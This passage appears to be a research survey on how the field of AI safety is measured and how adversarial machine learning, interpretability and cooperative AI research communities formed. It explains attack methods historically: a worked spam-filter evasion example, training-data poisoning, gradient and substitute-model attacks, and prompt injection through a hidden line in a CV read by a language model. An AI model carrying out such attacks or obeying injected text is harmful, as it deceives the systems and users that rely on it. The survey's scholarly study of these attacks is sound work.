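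According to the *Documentation* for ETO's database, staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition and agreed on 75%, so the labels don't give a classifier a clear standard to learn. ETO then wrote 83 rules, 69 of them based on words in the text, the place of publication or the date, and used these to train the classifier. Of the articles the classifier accepted, 73.1% were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall).

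*Whose Safety?* used a language model to select papers in two stages. In the first, the model kept any doubtful paper, because a later check could remove a paper included by mistake but could not recover one that had been left out. This left 3,172 candidate safety papers. In the second, the model used a longer prompt to judge how central safety was to each paper, and it dropped 990 in which safety was only a side issue.

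Silva and Oduro then repeated both stages on samples with a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them at the first stage, and on 85% at the second. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most candidates pass and two careless judges would often agree. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

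Here κ was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. A different correction for chance, designed for cases where one answer is much more common than the others, gave 0.79.

Finally, one of the two researchers reviewed the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's own model on 96. In 18 of the 30 disagreements about the first stage, the study had kept a paper that the reviewer would have dropped. This check couldn't reveal papers that both models had mislabeled in the same way, because the reviewer never saw them.

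Correcting labels by hand doesn't recover missing papers either. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* used GPT-4o to sort company papers into categories, followed by manual review. A reader still pointed out interpretability papers from Google DeepMind that seemed to be missing.

### A small error rate in a rare subject

Suppose a conference accepts 10,000 papers and 4% of them, or 400, are about safety. A classifier finds all 400 but also wrongly accepts 2% of the other 9,600, which is 192 papers. It reports 592 safety papers, and for about every two correct ones there is one mistake. In general, if b is the true share of safety papers, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

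precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

The same classifier does much worse when the subject is rarer. If the true share were 0.5%, it would select 50 safety papers and wrongly include 199 others. A constant error rate also makes growth look smaller. A real rise from 0.5% to 6.4%, about 13-fold, would appear as a rise from 2.5% to 8.3%, or little more than threefold.

The false-positive rate in the conference studies must have been below 2% in their early years. In 2019 the tracker's model accepted only 9 of 2,701 papers, so the rate would have been about 0.3% even if all nine were mistakes. If it stayed that low, false positives would hardly affect the total for 2026. But it may have risen, because many more papers now study the behaviour of language models for ordinary commercial reasons, and their abstracts can sound like safety research.

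ETO's precision of 73.1% is difficult to apply to its 45,000 articles. Its reported scores imply that about 31% of the articles in its test set were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the others. At that error rate, it would have flagged well over a tenth of all AI research, but it flagged about 2%, so typical AI articles must be much easier to reject than those in the test set. How much easier is unknown. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the literature, the whole literature is about 2.25 million articles, and a false-positive rate of only 0.5% would mean that about 11,000 of the 45,000, a quarter, were wrongly included.

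### Work outside the conferences

Both conference studies leave out workshop papers, preprints and company reports. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind. One is a progress update in which the interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful patterns inside a model, and said it would make work on them a lower priority. A count of conference papers would exclude this update, even though a major team's change of direction matters to anyone following interpretability.

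Forum posts and preprints are harder to add than another conference. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a database of papers, had no settled method yet for including posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers publish. Posts range from finished experiments to brief comments, so someone has to decide which are research. Preprints also bring in more irrelevant papers. *The Guardrail*, which uses a language model to pick safety papers from new preprints, reports that it includes some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones.

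ETO includes preprints, so it has to recognise when a preprint and a conference paper are the same work. It treats two records as one article if, for instance, they share a title and a year. It could count an article twice if the title, abstract and references all change before publication. ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete, and that it covers few articles published only in Chinese.

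No public database includes work that companies keep to themselves. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac warns that some commercial and military research is never published, and that ETO has no way to estimate how much. A company that stopped publishing its safety research would seem to be doing less of it, even if its safety team had grown.

### When the author is a company or a model

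Even a complete set of papers would help map collaboration only if the names on them showed who did the work. That can no longer be assumed in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

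These practices distort a coauthorship network in opposite ways. If six people at a company write a paper and only the company's name appears, the network omits the 15 links between them. Listing a model as an author can connect people who have never met. In the earlier network of six authors, Ana and Ben wrote one paper together and Farid wrote one alone. If both papers also listed Claude as an author, Farid would join the same component as everyone else, and Claude would have a betweenness of 5, higher than anyone except Chloe. Deleting Claude from the data would fix this, but no similar correction can identify the people who wrote a paper signed only by a company.

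Most use of AI doesn't show in the author list. Silva and Oduro list only themselves as authors, but state that they used Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, revise text and help review code. Databases seldom have a searchable field for such statements. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) wanted to find out how mathematicians disclose AI use, and so opened every new preprint in two areas of mathematics from one week in September and noted whether it had a statement. This method can find only what authors choose to disclose, and one of De Bie's aims was to remind them of their responsibility to report their methods properly.

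Paper counts are also becoming a worse guide to how many people work in a field. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a language model can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. AI safety research often requires experiments that take longer than an hour, so the effect there may be smaller. Still, the rise from 370 safety papers in 2024 to 744 in 2025 could mean that there were twice as many researchers or that the same researchers wrote twice as much. Neither conference study counted researchers.

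## How computer security and machine learning became one subfield

Adversarial machine learning began twice, with work on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks about ten years later. By 2022, people from both lines of work were organising meetings together. The author lists of early papers and the attendance lists of small meetings show part of how computer security and machine learning researchers came to work on the same problem, which paper counts cannot show.

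### Spam filters and the first attacks

Spam was an obvious place to start because the attackers already existed. Spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and added harmless words to their messages. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began hiding the text inside an attached picture. When filters started reading the text in pictures, spammers obscured it with random noise, so that it resembled the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spam bots.

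Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues turned this contest into a research problem in 2004 and proposed retraining the filter repeatedly on simulated attacks. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied an attacker who cannot see inside the filter and must learn about it by sending test messages.

The filters in these papers were linear, which means that they add up a weight for each word:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

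where xᵢ is 1 if word i appears in the message and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight the filter has learned for that word. Suppose that two invented filters mark a message as spam when its score is above 3.

| Word | Weight in filter A | Weight in filter B |
|---|---|---|
| pills | +4 | +2 |
| cheap | +2 | +2 |
| buy | +1 | +2 |
| today | +1 | +2 |
| agenda | −3 | −2 |
| minutes | −2 | −2 |
| thanks | −1 | −2 |

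The message "Buy cheap pills today" scores 8 with either filter. To get past filter A, the spammer first targets the words with the largest weights. Writing "pi11s" instead of "pills" removes 4 points, because the filter has no weight for the new spelling, and adding the word "agenda" removes another 3. The message now scores 1 and gets through, and readers can still understand it.

Filter B spreads its weights evenly, so each change removes only 2 points and the spammer needs three changes. Researchers were proposing such defences before 2010. They make evasion harder but don't prevent it, and they can reduce accuracy. For example, the legitimate message "Shall we buy lunch today?" scores 2 with filter A but 4 with filter B, which wrongly marks it as spam.

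A spammer can also attack a filter while it is still learning. If they send a lot of spam containing words such as "agenda" and "minutes", a filter that trains on it will learn to treat those words as signs of spam and start blocking ordinary office mail. Researchers call this poisoning, and they call an attack on a trained model evasion.

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley published the first general taxonomy of such attacks. It classifies them by whether they act on the training data or on a finished model, whether they slip something past the system or make it unusable, and whether they have a specific target or are indiscriminate. The office-mail attack, for instance, is an indiscriminate attack on training data that makes the filter unusable. Because the categories aren't specific to email, researchers could also apply them to virus scanners, fingerprint readers and, later,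 neural networks.

The new subject soon had venues in both machine learning and computer security. The 2007 workshop at NIPS led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. The AISec workshop began in 2008 and held its 18th edition in October 2025 alongside CCS, the main security conference of the computing society ACM.

In September 2012, 29 researchers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts small computer science meetings. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, the topic grew out of independent projects in both disciplines. The participants included Lowd, three of the five people who wrote the 2006 taxonomy, and four researchers from the University of Cagliari, among them Biggio and Roli. Three participants worked for companies and one for Germany's federal office for information security. Joseph, Laskov and colleagues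 (2013) called the study of learning among adversaries "an emerging discipline" in the manifesto that followed the meeting, also titled *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*.

### A second start in deep learning

At that time many researchers hoped nonlinear models would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who had both been at Dagstuhl, built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive method got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear classifier. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

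They were wrong, because their attack suited linear classifiers. An attacker can read a linear filter's weights to find which word matters most. A nonlinear model has no single list of weights, but it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each input feature. The attacker can change the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recompute the gradient, and repeat.

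In September 2013, Biggio, Šrndić, Laskov and five colleagues published an attack that fooled nonlinear classifiers and neural networks, including some that read handwritten digits. They also showed that an attacker without access to a model could train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and reuse the result against the target. Šrndić and Laskov then used the method to break the kind of malicious-PDF detector they had thought robust.

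The Dagstuhl meeting probably strengthened an existing collaboration. Six of the paper's eight authors had been there a year earlier, but three of them, Biggio, Laskov and Blaine Nelson, had already published together on poisoning in the summer of 2012.

In work presented in April 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a deep neural network's answer. They wanted to know which features of a picture the network relies on, and were not thinking about attackers. They expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of an object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

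The two groups had solved slightly different problems. For a picture x and an altered version x′, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d measures how different the pictures are and f is the network's answer. In the form that Biggio's group later used, the attacker wants to

maximise (score of a wrong answer − score of the right answer) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

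The first problem measures how sensitive a model is. Its solution barely crosses the boundary between two answers, so a slight change to the model may undo it. In the second, the attacker is allowed a fixed amount of change and uses all of it to make the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later used high-confidence attacks to break several defences that had withstood minimal changes.

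### How much the second group rediscovered

Biggio and Roli's claim that the second group rediscovered known results is strongest for methods. Training a deep network on simulated attacks, now a standard defence, resembles what Dalvi and colleagues did with spam filters in 2004. The 2013 paper included attacks that use a substitute model and attacks that use repeated gradient steps, and researchers working on deep networks later developed both independently.

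The field may have wasted some effort rediscovering an attack. A defence called distillation made a network's gradient hard for attackers to use, and researchers then broke it by training a substitute with a usable gradient. Biggio's group had already described essentially the same attack for attackers with limited knowledge.

The argument is weaker for the central discovery. Biggio and Roli themselves call it a "parallel discovery", and the two papers appeared only seven months apart. Before 2013, security researchers had known for years that linear filters were vulnerable, but some still believed nonlinear models were safer. They were therefore about ten years ahead of Szegedy and colleagues on spam filters, but less than a year ahead on neural networks.

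Much of what Szegedy and colleagues found was also new. A person comparing the two pictures would notice nothing wrong, whereas a reader can see that "pi11s" is misspelled. Such small changes can fool a model partly because a picture has so many inputs. Suppose a linear model scores a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255 and a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel from black to white moves the score by 2.55. Shifting every pixel by one step of brightness, in whichever direction helps the attacker, moves it by 100.

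The finding also revealed a weakness in what deep networks learn that the work on spam filters had not predicted. A network can represent two nearly identical pictures very differently, and it can represent an altered picture in a way that is indistinguishable from how it represents pictures of something else. According to Biggio and Roli, a developer can fix this only by retraining or redesigning the deeper layers.

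Researchers in both disciplines forgot the earlier work. Biggio and Roli found the wrong start date of 2014 in papers on computer security as well as computer vision. The more important division was probably between people who had worked on older kinds of model and people who arrived with deep learning. The newcomers soon outnumbered the others. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 preprints on deep networks and adversarial inputs from a two-year period.

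### How the two lines met

In January 2021 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the German Research Foundation (DFG) invited senior researchers from both fields to discuss security and machine learning, and in May they presented a draft agenda to a wider group online. In *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*, McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021) set out research questions on securing machine learning, explainability, fairness and privacy. They listed "fragmented communities and approaches" among the obstacles. Machine-learning researchers and specialists in formal verification, who prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, rarely attended the same conferences. German and American researchers worked together mostly as individuals, without any large joint programme.

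McDaniel and colleagues also described a dispute over which attackers a defender should realistically expect, which matters because a defence that works against an attacker who can only query the model may fail against one who has a copy of it. Two of the contributors, Konrad Rieck and Felix Freiling, had attended the 2012 Dagstuhl meeting. Others were legal scholars, whom that meeting had not included.

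Dagstuhl hosted a second meeting in July 2022. Biggio, Laskov and Rieck, who had all attended the first in 2012, organised it with Carlini, who worked at Google and had become known for breaking defences for deep networks. At least five people from the first meeting took part. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, lists the questions they discussed, many of which continue a discussion from 2012.

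| Subject | Dagstuhl 2012 | Dagstuhl 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Using machine learning in security tools, and protecting those tools | Protecting machine learning wherever people use it |
| Attackers | How to include an adversary in the design of a learning algorithm | Which attacks are likely in practice, and in which domains besides images |
| Guarantees | Algorithms with provable security, possibly using game theory | How to define robustness formally, and what guarantees to expect |
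| Explanations | Making models transparent enough for security staff to trust | Whether anyone can trust the explanations |
| Testing | A need for benchmarks | Too much reuse of the same benchmarks, according to one speaker |

The most striking change was in the attention given to images. In 2012 Joseph and colleagues listed computer vision, mainly for identifying people, alongside plagiarism detection as a possible application outside traditional security. Ten years later the organisers had to ask where attacks might appear besides images. Progress on formal guarantees, however, was limited. Joseph and colleagues had noted how little research there was on provably robust methods, and in 2022 the organisers still wrote that most defences relied on heuristics and lacked formal guarantees.

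A permanent conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), followed in 2023. Its call for papers includes attacks, defences, privacy, verification and fairness. The fourth edition was held in Munich in March 2026. Rieck, who had attended the first Dagstuhl meeting 14 years earlier, was one of the two programme chairs, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026).

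By then most of the attention had moved to language models, which gave both disciplines a new target. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against these models, argues that the field's problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the answer is wrong and the change to the picture stays within an agreed limit, whereas an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the chatbot produces something "harmful", which is much harder to define formally. Undisclosed changes to chatbots also make it nearly impossible to reproduce a result or compare two methods.

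Governments took up the subject during the same period. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of attacks draws directly on the older research community through its co-author Alina Oprea, who had earlier written a survey of poisoning attacks with Biggio and Roli.

### What the parent disciplines reward

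Machine-learning security is now a large part of security research. In *Four decades of security and privacy research*, Demir, Böttger and colleagues (2026) used a topic model to sort 13,134 papers from 11 security conferences. They combined several topics on the security of machine learning and counted 68 papers in 2020 and 173 in 2023. The 2023 count was about 11% of that year's total, more than for any other research area. In a manual check, the model had assigned a suitable topic to about 85% of papers.

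Security conferences, however, seem to prefer papers about attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) labelled the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy as attack, defence or other. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24.

| Place of publication | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
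|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

All four leading security conferences publish more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 at CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. The figure for AI venues combines opposite tendencies, since NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI all publish more defence papers than attack papers, while the three main computer vision conferences publish between 4.6 and 17 attack papers for each defence paper.

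Zhang suggests that an attack paper has less to prove. The attack needs to break only one model once, perhaps under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the model much less useful. That applies at every conference, so it cannot explain why ICML and USENIX Security differ. A likely reason is that a defence is often a new way to train a model, the kind of work machine-learning conferences usually publish, whereas security researchers have long built reputations by breaking systems that people trusted.

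The overall ratio of 1.24 is sensitive to the choice of reviews. Zhang's sample contains only papers cited in 16 reviews, and two of these reviews have a large effect. One covers attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, and it cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other covers certified robustness, a family of defences with mathematical guarantees, and it cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 1.40 attack papers for each defence paper. Without the first review this ratio would be 1.10, and without the second it would be 1.92.

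Some labels are also debatable. Zhang counts tools that protect people from facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, although their users would probably call them defences. Counting published papers also can't show what reviewers reward without counting the papers they rejected. If security researchers submit twice as many attack papers as defence papers, a conference that accepts both at the same rate will still publish twice as many attack papers.

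The difference between venues has better support, because it agrees with a separate count that did not depend on which papers later reviews cited. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% were about attacks, or about 2.6 attack papers for every defence paper.

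An excess of attack papers may not be a problem. A young field has to find out how systems fail before it can protect them, and defences designed too early may guard against the wrong thing. Zhang takes this argument seriously but points out that the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, whereas an early-stage gap should shrink as a field matures. This is not conclusive, because the field's targets kept changing. Image classifiers, speech recognition and language models each had an early stage, and several early stages in a row would look like one lasting gap. Zhang's data include the year of each cited paper, so following the ratio within a single topic could test this.

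A second reply is that companies may have good defences that they do not publish. Zhang accepts that this could make defence look scarcer than it is, but answers that other researchers cannot test or build on unpublished methods.

### Published attacks and real attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues complained instead that the sophisticated attacks in this literature bore little resemblance to what criminals did. Three of the six researchers worked at security companies and one at Meta. Four of the six had taken part in the Dagstuhl seminar five months before their paper appeared, and several of the seminar's questions were about attacks in practice.

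Their main evidence came from a commercial system that recognises phishing pages, which imitate the website of a bank or another company to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about half of them to find 100 that someone might have altered to fool the system. The tricks were simple, and nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient. In 25 cases the page showed the company's name in a different style, in 23 the logo was blurry, and in 20 the attacker had cropped the image.

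The sample contains only pages that made the system uncertain, so it would have missed any gradient attack good enough to make the system confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. The study is good evidence that simple tricks were common and often effective, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks were absent.

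They give two more reasons why laboratory attacks might not work on real systems. The first is that a real system contains much more than one model. At Facebook, a spammer had to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before reaching the kind of content classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer could not tell which layer had caught them.

Researchers also often measure an attacker's effort badly. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams succeeded completely. The winners sent the fewest queries, 320, but needed two people and 42 days. The third-place entrant, working alone, sent 608 queries but finished in 12 days. Researchers usually count an attack with fewer queries as easier, but a criminal would probably rather send more queries and save a month of work.

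The 88 papers mostly studied other conditions. Of these papers, 63% studied images and only 5% studied malware, phishing or network intrusion, the problems the field started with. One in five included an experiment on a real system, and 27% did not mention costs.

Other evidence on real attacks against ordinary classifiers is sparse. At the 2022 seminar, Kathrin Grosse reported that she had found real cases of both poisoning and evasion in her surveys of practitioners, though neither seemed frequent. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) still describes a decade of robustness research as having little demonstrated practical effect. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for its account of how attackers behave, so it adds little independent evidence.

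The biggest change has been the shift to language models as targets. To attack one, a person only has to write something that the model will read, such as a hidden line in a job applicant's CV. This costs almost nothing and needs no knowledge of gradients, so it is the kind of attack that Apruzzese and colleagues found criminals using. Researchers now study it too, which probably brings published attacks closer to real ones than they were in 2022. The possible damage has also grown, because companies now let models act on what they read. The main talk listed for AISec in 2025, by an engineer from the security company Palo Alto Networks, was about securing AI agents.

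None of this shows how often real attacks on language models succeed. Researchers may also still be testing what is convenient. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* makes that complaint about a neighbouring topic, the use of language models in cyberattacks. Researchers there test what models can do much more often than they study what criminals do with them.

### Dating the merger

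Meetings and conferences show that the two lines of research came into contact, but not when most of their researchers became one connected network. No study seems to have tracked the coauthorship network of machine-learning security year by year. The closest is *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning* (Paracha and Arshad, 2024), which covers publications from 2000 to 2023 and credits Biggio with 143 coauthors, more than anyone else. That makes him a good candidate for a broker between groups, but his total does not show when the groups joined.

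Two larger studies do not answer the question either. Demir and colleagues built a network of 509,384 authors, 99.99% of them in a single component, but it covers all of security research, includes those researchers' coauthors from any field, and combines links from all years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracked collaboration over time in five subfields of AI and found that links between clusters of authors had strengthened by 2020–2024. But its maps include only the 150 most productive authors in each subfield and period, so they might omit someone who connects two groups with a single paper.

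The data needed to determine when a giant component formed in machine-learning security already exist. ETO's country table, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, implies a total of about 33,000 English-language articles for 2019 to 2024. A study would also need the much smaller number of papers from 2004 to 2018, and the author names, year and place of publication for each paper. DBLP, a public index of computer science papers, has most of this information, although Demir and colleagues found that 9% of the author names in their data could belong to several people.

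A study could select papers as *Twenty Years of Network Science* (Molontay and Nagy, 2020) did, by collecting those that cite at least one of several milestones. That paper used three milestones and found 31,763 papers. For this subfield, the milestones would have to come from both lines of research, for example the 2004 paper on spam, the 2006 taxonomy, and the papers of 2013 and 2014. If the study used only the 2014 paper, it would miss most of the earlier researchers and wrongly date the field's beginning to that year. Many people also cite the 2014 paper in passing, so the study would have to exclude work that isn't about attacks or defences.

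The study could then draw the network for each year, using only recent links, and mark every author by whether they first published in security or in machine learning. It could look for the year in which the largest component starts to hold a substantial share of both groups. It could also remove Biggio and a few other well-connected people to see whether the component splits into separate parts. The report of the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar names Biggio and Carlini together as organisers and editors, so if it counts as a paper, their two groups were linked by then at the latest. The first link between the two lines of research probably formed several years earlier, and may well have come from less prominent people.

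## How interpretability and cooperative AI formed by other routes

Attackers gave researchers in computer security and machine learning a shared problem to work on. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside machine-learning models, had no such shared problem and grew mostly within machine learning. Cooperative AI, the study of how AI can help people and machines find ways to benefit one another, began with a written plan for a field, and a founding donation followed within five months.

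### From visualisation to circuits

Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before the work was called interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network's units can learn to encode recognisable features of concepts. Interest grew once deep learning began to work. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a way to visualise what each layer of an image classifier had learned. Early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others soon found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

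Inspecting neurons by hand was slow, so researchers in natural language processing (NLP) turned to probing. They might feed a network thousands of sentences, record the numbers it computes for each word at one layer, and train a small classifier to tell from those numbers whether the word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains information about nouns. But the network may never use that information, and a powerful classifier may have learned to recognise nouns by itself. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones.

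These NLP researchers gained a regular venue in 2018 with the first BlackboxNLP workshop. ACL, the main NLP conference, added a track for interpretability in 2020.

In computer vision, the dominant interpretability method was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. By 2020 several studies had cast doubt on it. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from methods like this. He and his colleagues at OpenAI treated a network as a set of circuits, in which neurons that detect simple features feed into neurons that detect more complex ones, and tried to work out each step.

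They published this work from March 2020 to April 2021 in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped to start. Carter and Olah (2017), both then at Google, had announced the journal in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. In July 2021, just before interpretability's fastest growth, the editors paused *Distill*, the field's best-known journal, partly because they had come to doubt that a journal was better than encouraging authors to publish their own work (Distill, 2021).

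### Two communities studying the same models

Some of the circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the work shifted from image models to language models. One early result explained how a model can continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some of its attention heads, which use information from earlier text, locate a previous "A", and others attend to whatever came after it. Together they are called induction heads.

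This result excited NLP researchers, but they had already been studying attention heads, neurons and probes for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe what followed as a historical accident. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but when it moved to language, a community with similar aims already existed there. Many newcomers came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, often because they believed AI could threaten human survival. From 2021, the MATS training programme became an important route into the field. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know their community existed. Some newcomers argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems.

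When the newcomers began submitting papers to conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering existing results, as Biggio and Roli had complained in security. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. The reading lists in popular guides to the subject often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

The boundary between the communities made little technical sense. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular 2022 guide classed this technique as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique. Two other groups had used activation patching on neural networks in 2020.

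The word "mechanistic" now has at least four meanings. It can refer to research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, to any research on a model's internals, to the work of one particular community, or to interpretability in general. A study that selects papers by this word would therefore mix different methods and communities.

Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, and their evidence for the clash is largely social media posts. They may therefore overstate how much the newcomers missed, though the dates of the earlier papers support them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes two communities and a clash over rediscovery. It adds that both communities had AI safety as their goal, which is hard to believe of the early NLP researchers, since they spent much of their effort on finding out what networks had learned about grammar.

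The communities have since moved closer together. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and ICML hosted a workshop on it in 2024. Barez and colleagues write that scattered groups increasingly converged under the term. Their own list of 27 authors is some evidence of this, since it includes Saphra, Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad, who had published in the NLP tradition.

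It is hard to say when interpretability first received dedicated funding. The earliest candidate is the Distill Prize, which had a $125,000 endowment from Olah, two other individuals, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy awarded its $25,000 share in March 2017 as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. But the prize rewarded clear explanations of any topic in machine learning. Charities later gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. In the early years, salaries at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably mattered more, though companies rarely publish what they spend on one research topic.

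### A plan for cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) think cooperation requires four things: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and having institutions such as norms or laws. They explain commitment with the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would happily let them pass, but one of them might take the space. Everyone would be better off if the other drivers could make a believable promise not to take it.

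Cooperative AI grew mainly out of game theory and multi-agent research, which studies how several AI systems interact. It also drew on human–machine interaction, NLP and voting theory. Researchers had been simulating interacting agents since the 1970s, and in 1997 Sarit Kraus had already called for an interdisciplinary study of agents whose interests partly conflict.

Dafoe and colleagues argued that machine learning had concentrated on the wrong kind of game, one in which two players have no reason to cooperate because one side's gain is the other's loss. Its most famous successes, in chess, Go and poker, came in such games, which are mathematically convenient but rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the great majority the players share some interests.

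To check whether research had this bias, they sorted multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations to each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a rough guide to what a paper studies, but a gap this large is probably real.

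They described a new field as a bet that certain conversations would be productive and were not yet happening. They wanted the disciplines involved to share a theory and vocabulary. In Galison's terms, they hoped to design a common language in advance, whereas his physicists and engineers developed theirs as they traded.

### Whether a community existed before the money

In the public record, the plan for cooperative AI came before the funding. Dafoe and colleagues finished a first draft in August 2019, invited co-organisers for a workshop in June 2020, and held it at NeurIPS that December. On 4 May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page gives the donor's current name as Macroscopic Ventures. A donation of this size usually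 takes months to arrange, so the organisers may have expected the money by the time of the workshop, but probably not when they wrote the first draft.

The people also knew one another beforehand. Two of the six trustees listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, helped write the 2020 agenda, and three of their co-authors advise the foundation. Two more trustees, Eric Horvitz and Gillian Hadfield, appear in the agenda's acknowledgements.

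But this was a fairly narrow circle. Seven of the agenda's eight authors worked at DeepMind, and they said their review of earlier work leaned heavily towards multi-agent research. Researchers were certainly working on cooperation before the funding arrived, and a small group wanted to bring them together. It is much more doubtful that economists, political scientists and machine-learning researchers already formed one community. A coauthorship study of the years before 2021 could test this, but nobody seems to have done one.

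The first grants mostly strengthened existing research. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Vincent Conitzer received $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford received £166,370 for its first postdoctoral researcher. Both men now advise the foundation. Four of the 12 grants on the foundation's list at the end of 2024 went to projects led by people it names as advisers or affiliates. This could mean that the field is small, that the foundation favours people it knows, or that it recruits good grantees as advisers.

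Later grants funded work further from the parent disciplines. Stanford researchers in psychology and computer science received $500,000 to study how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' capacity for coercion and a Harvard project on negotiation in humanitarian crises.

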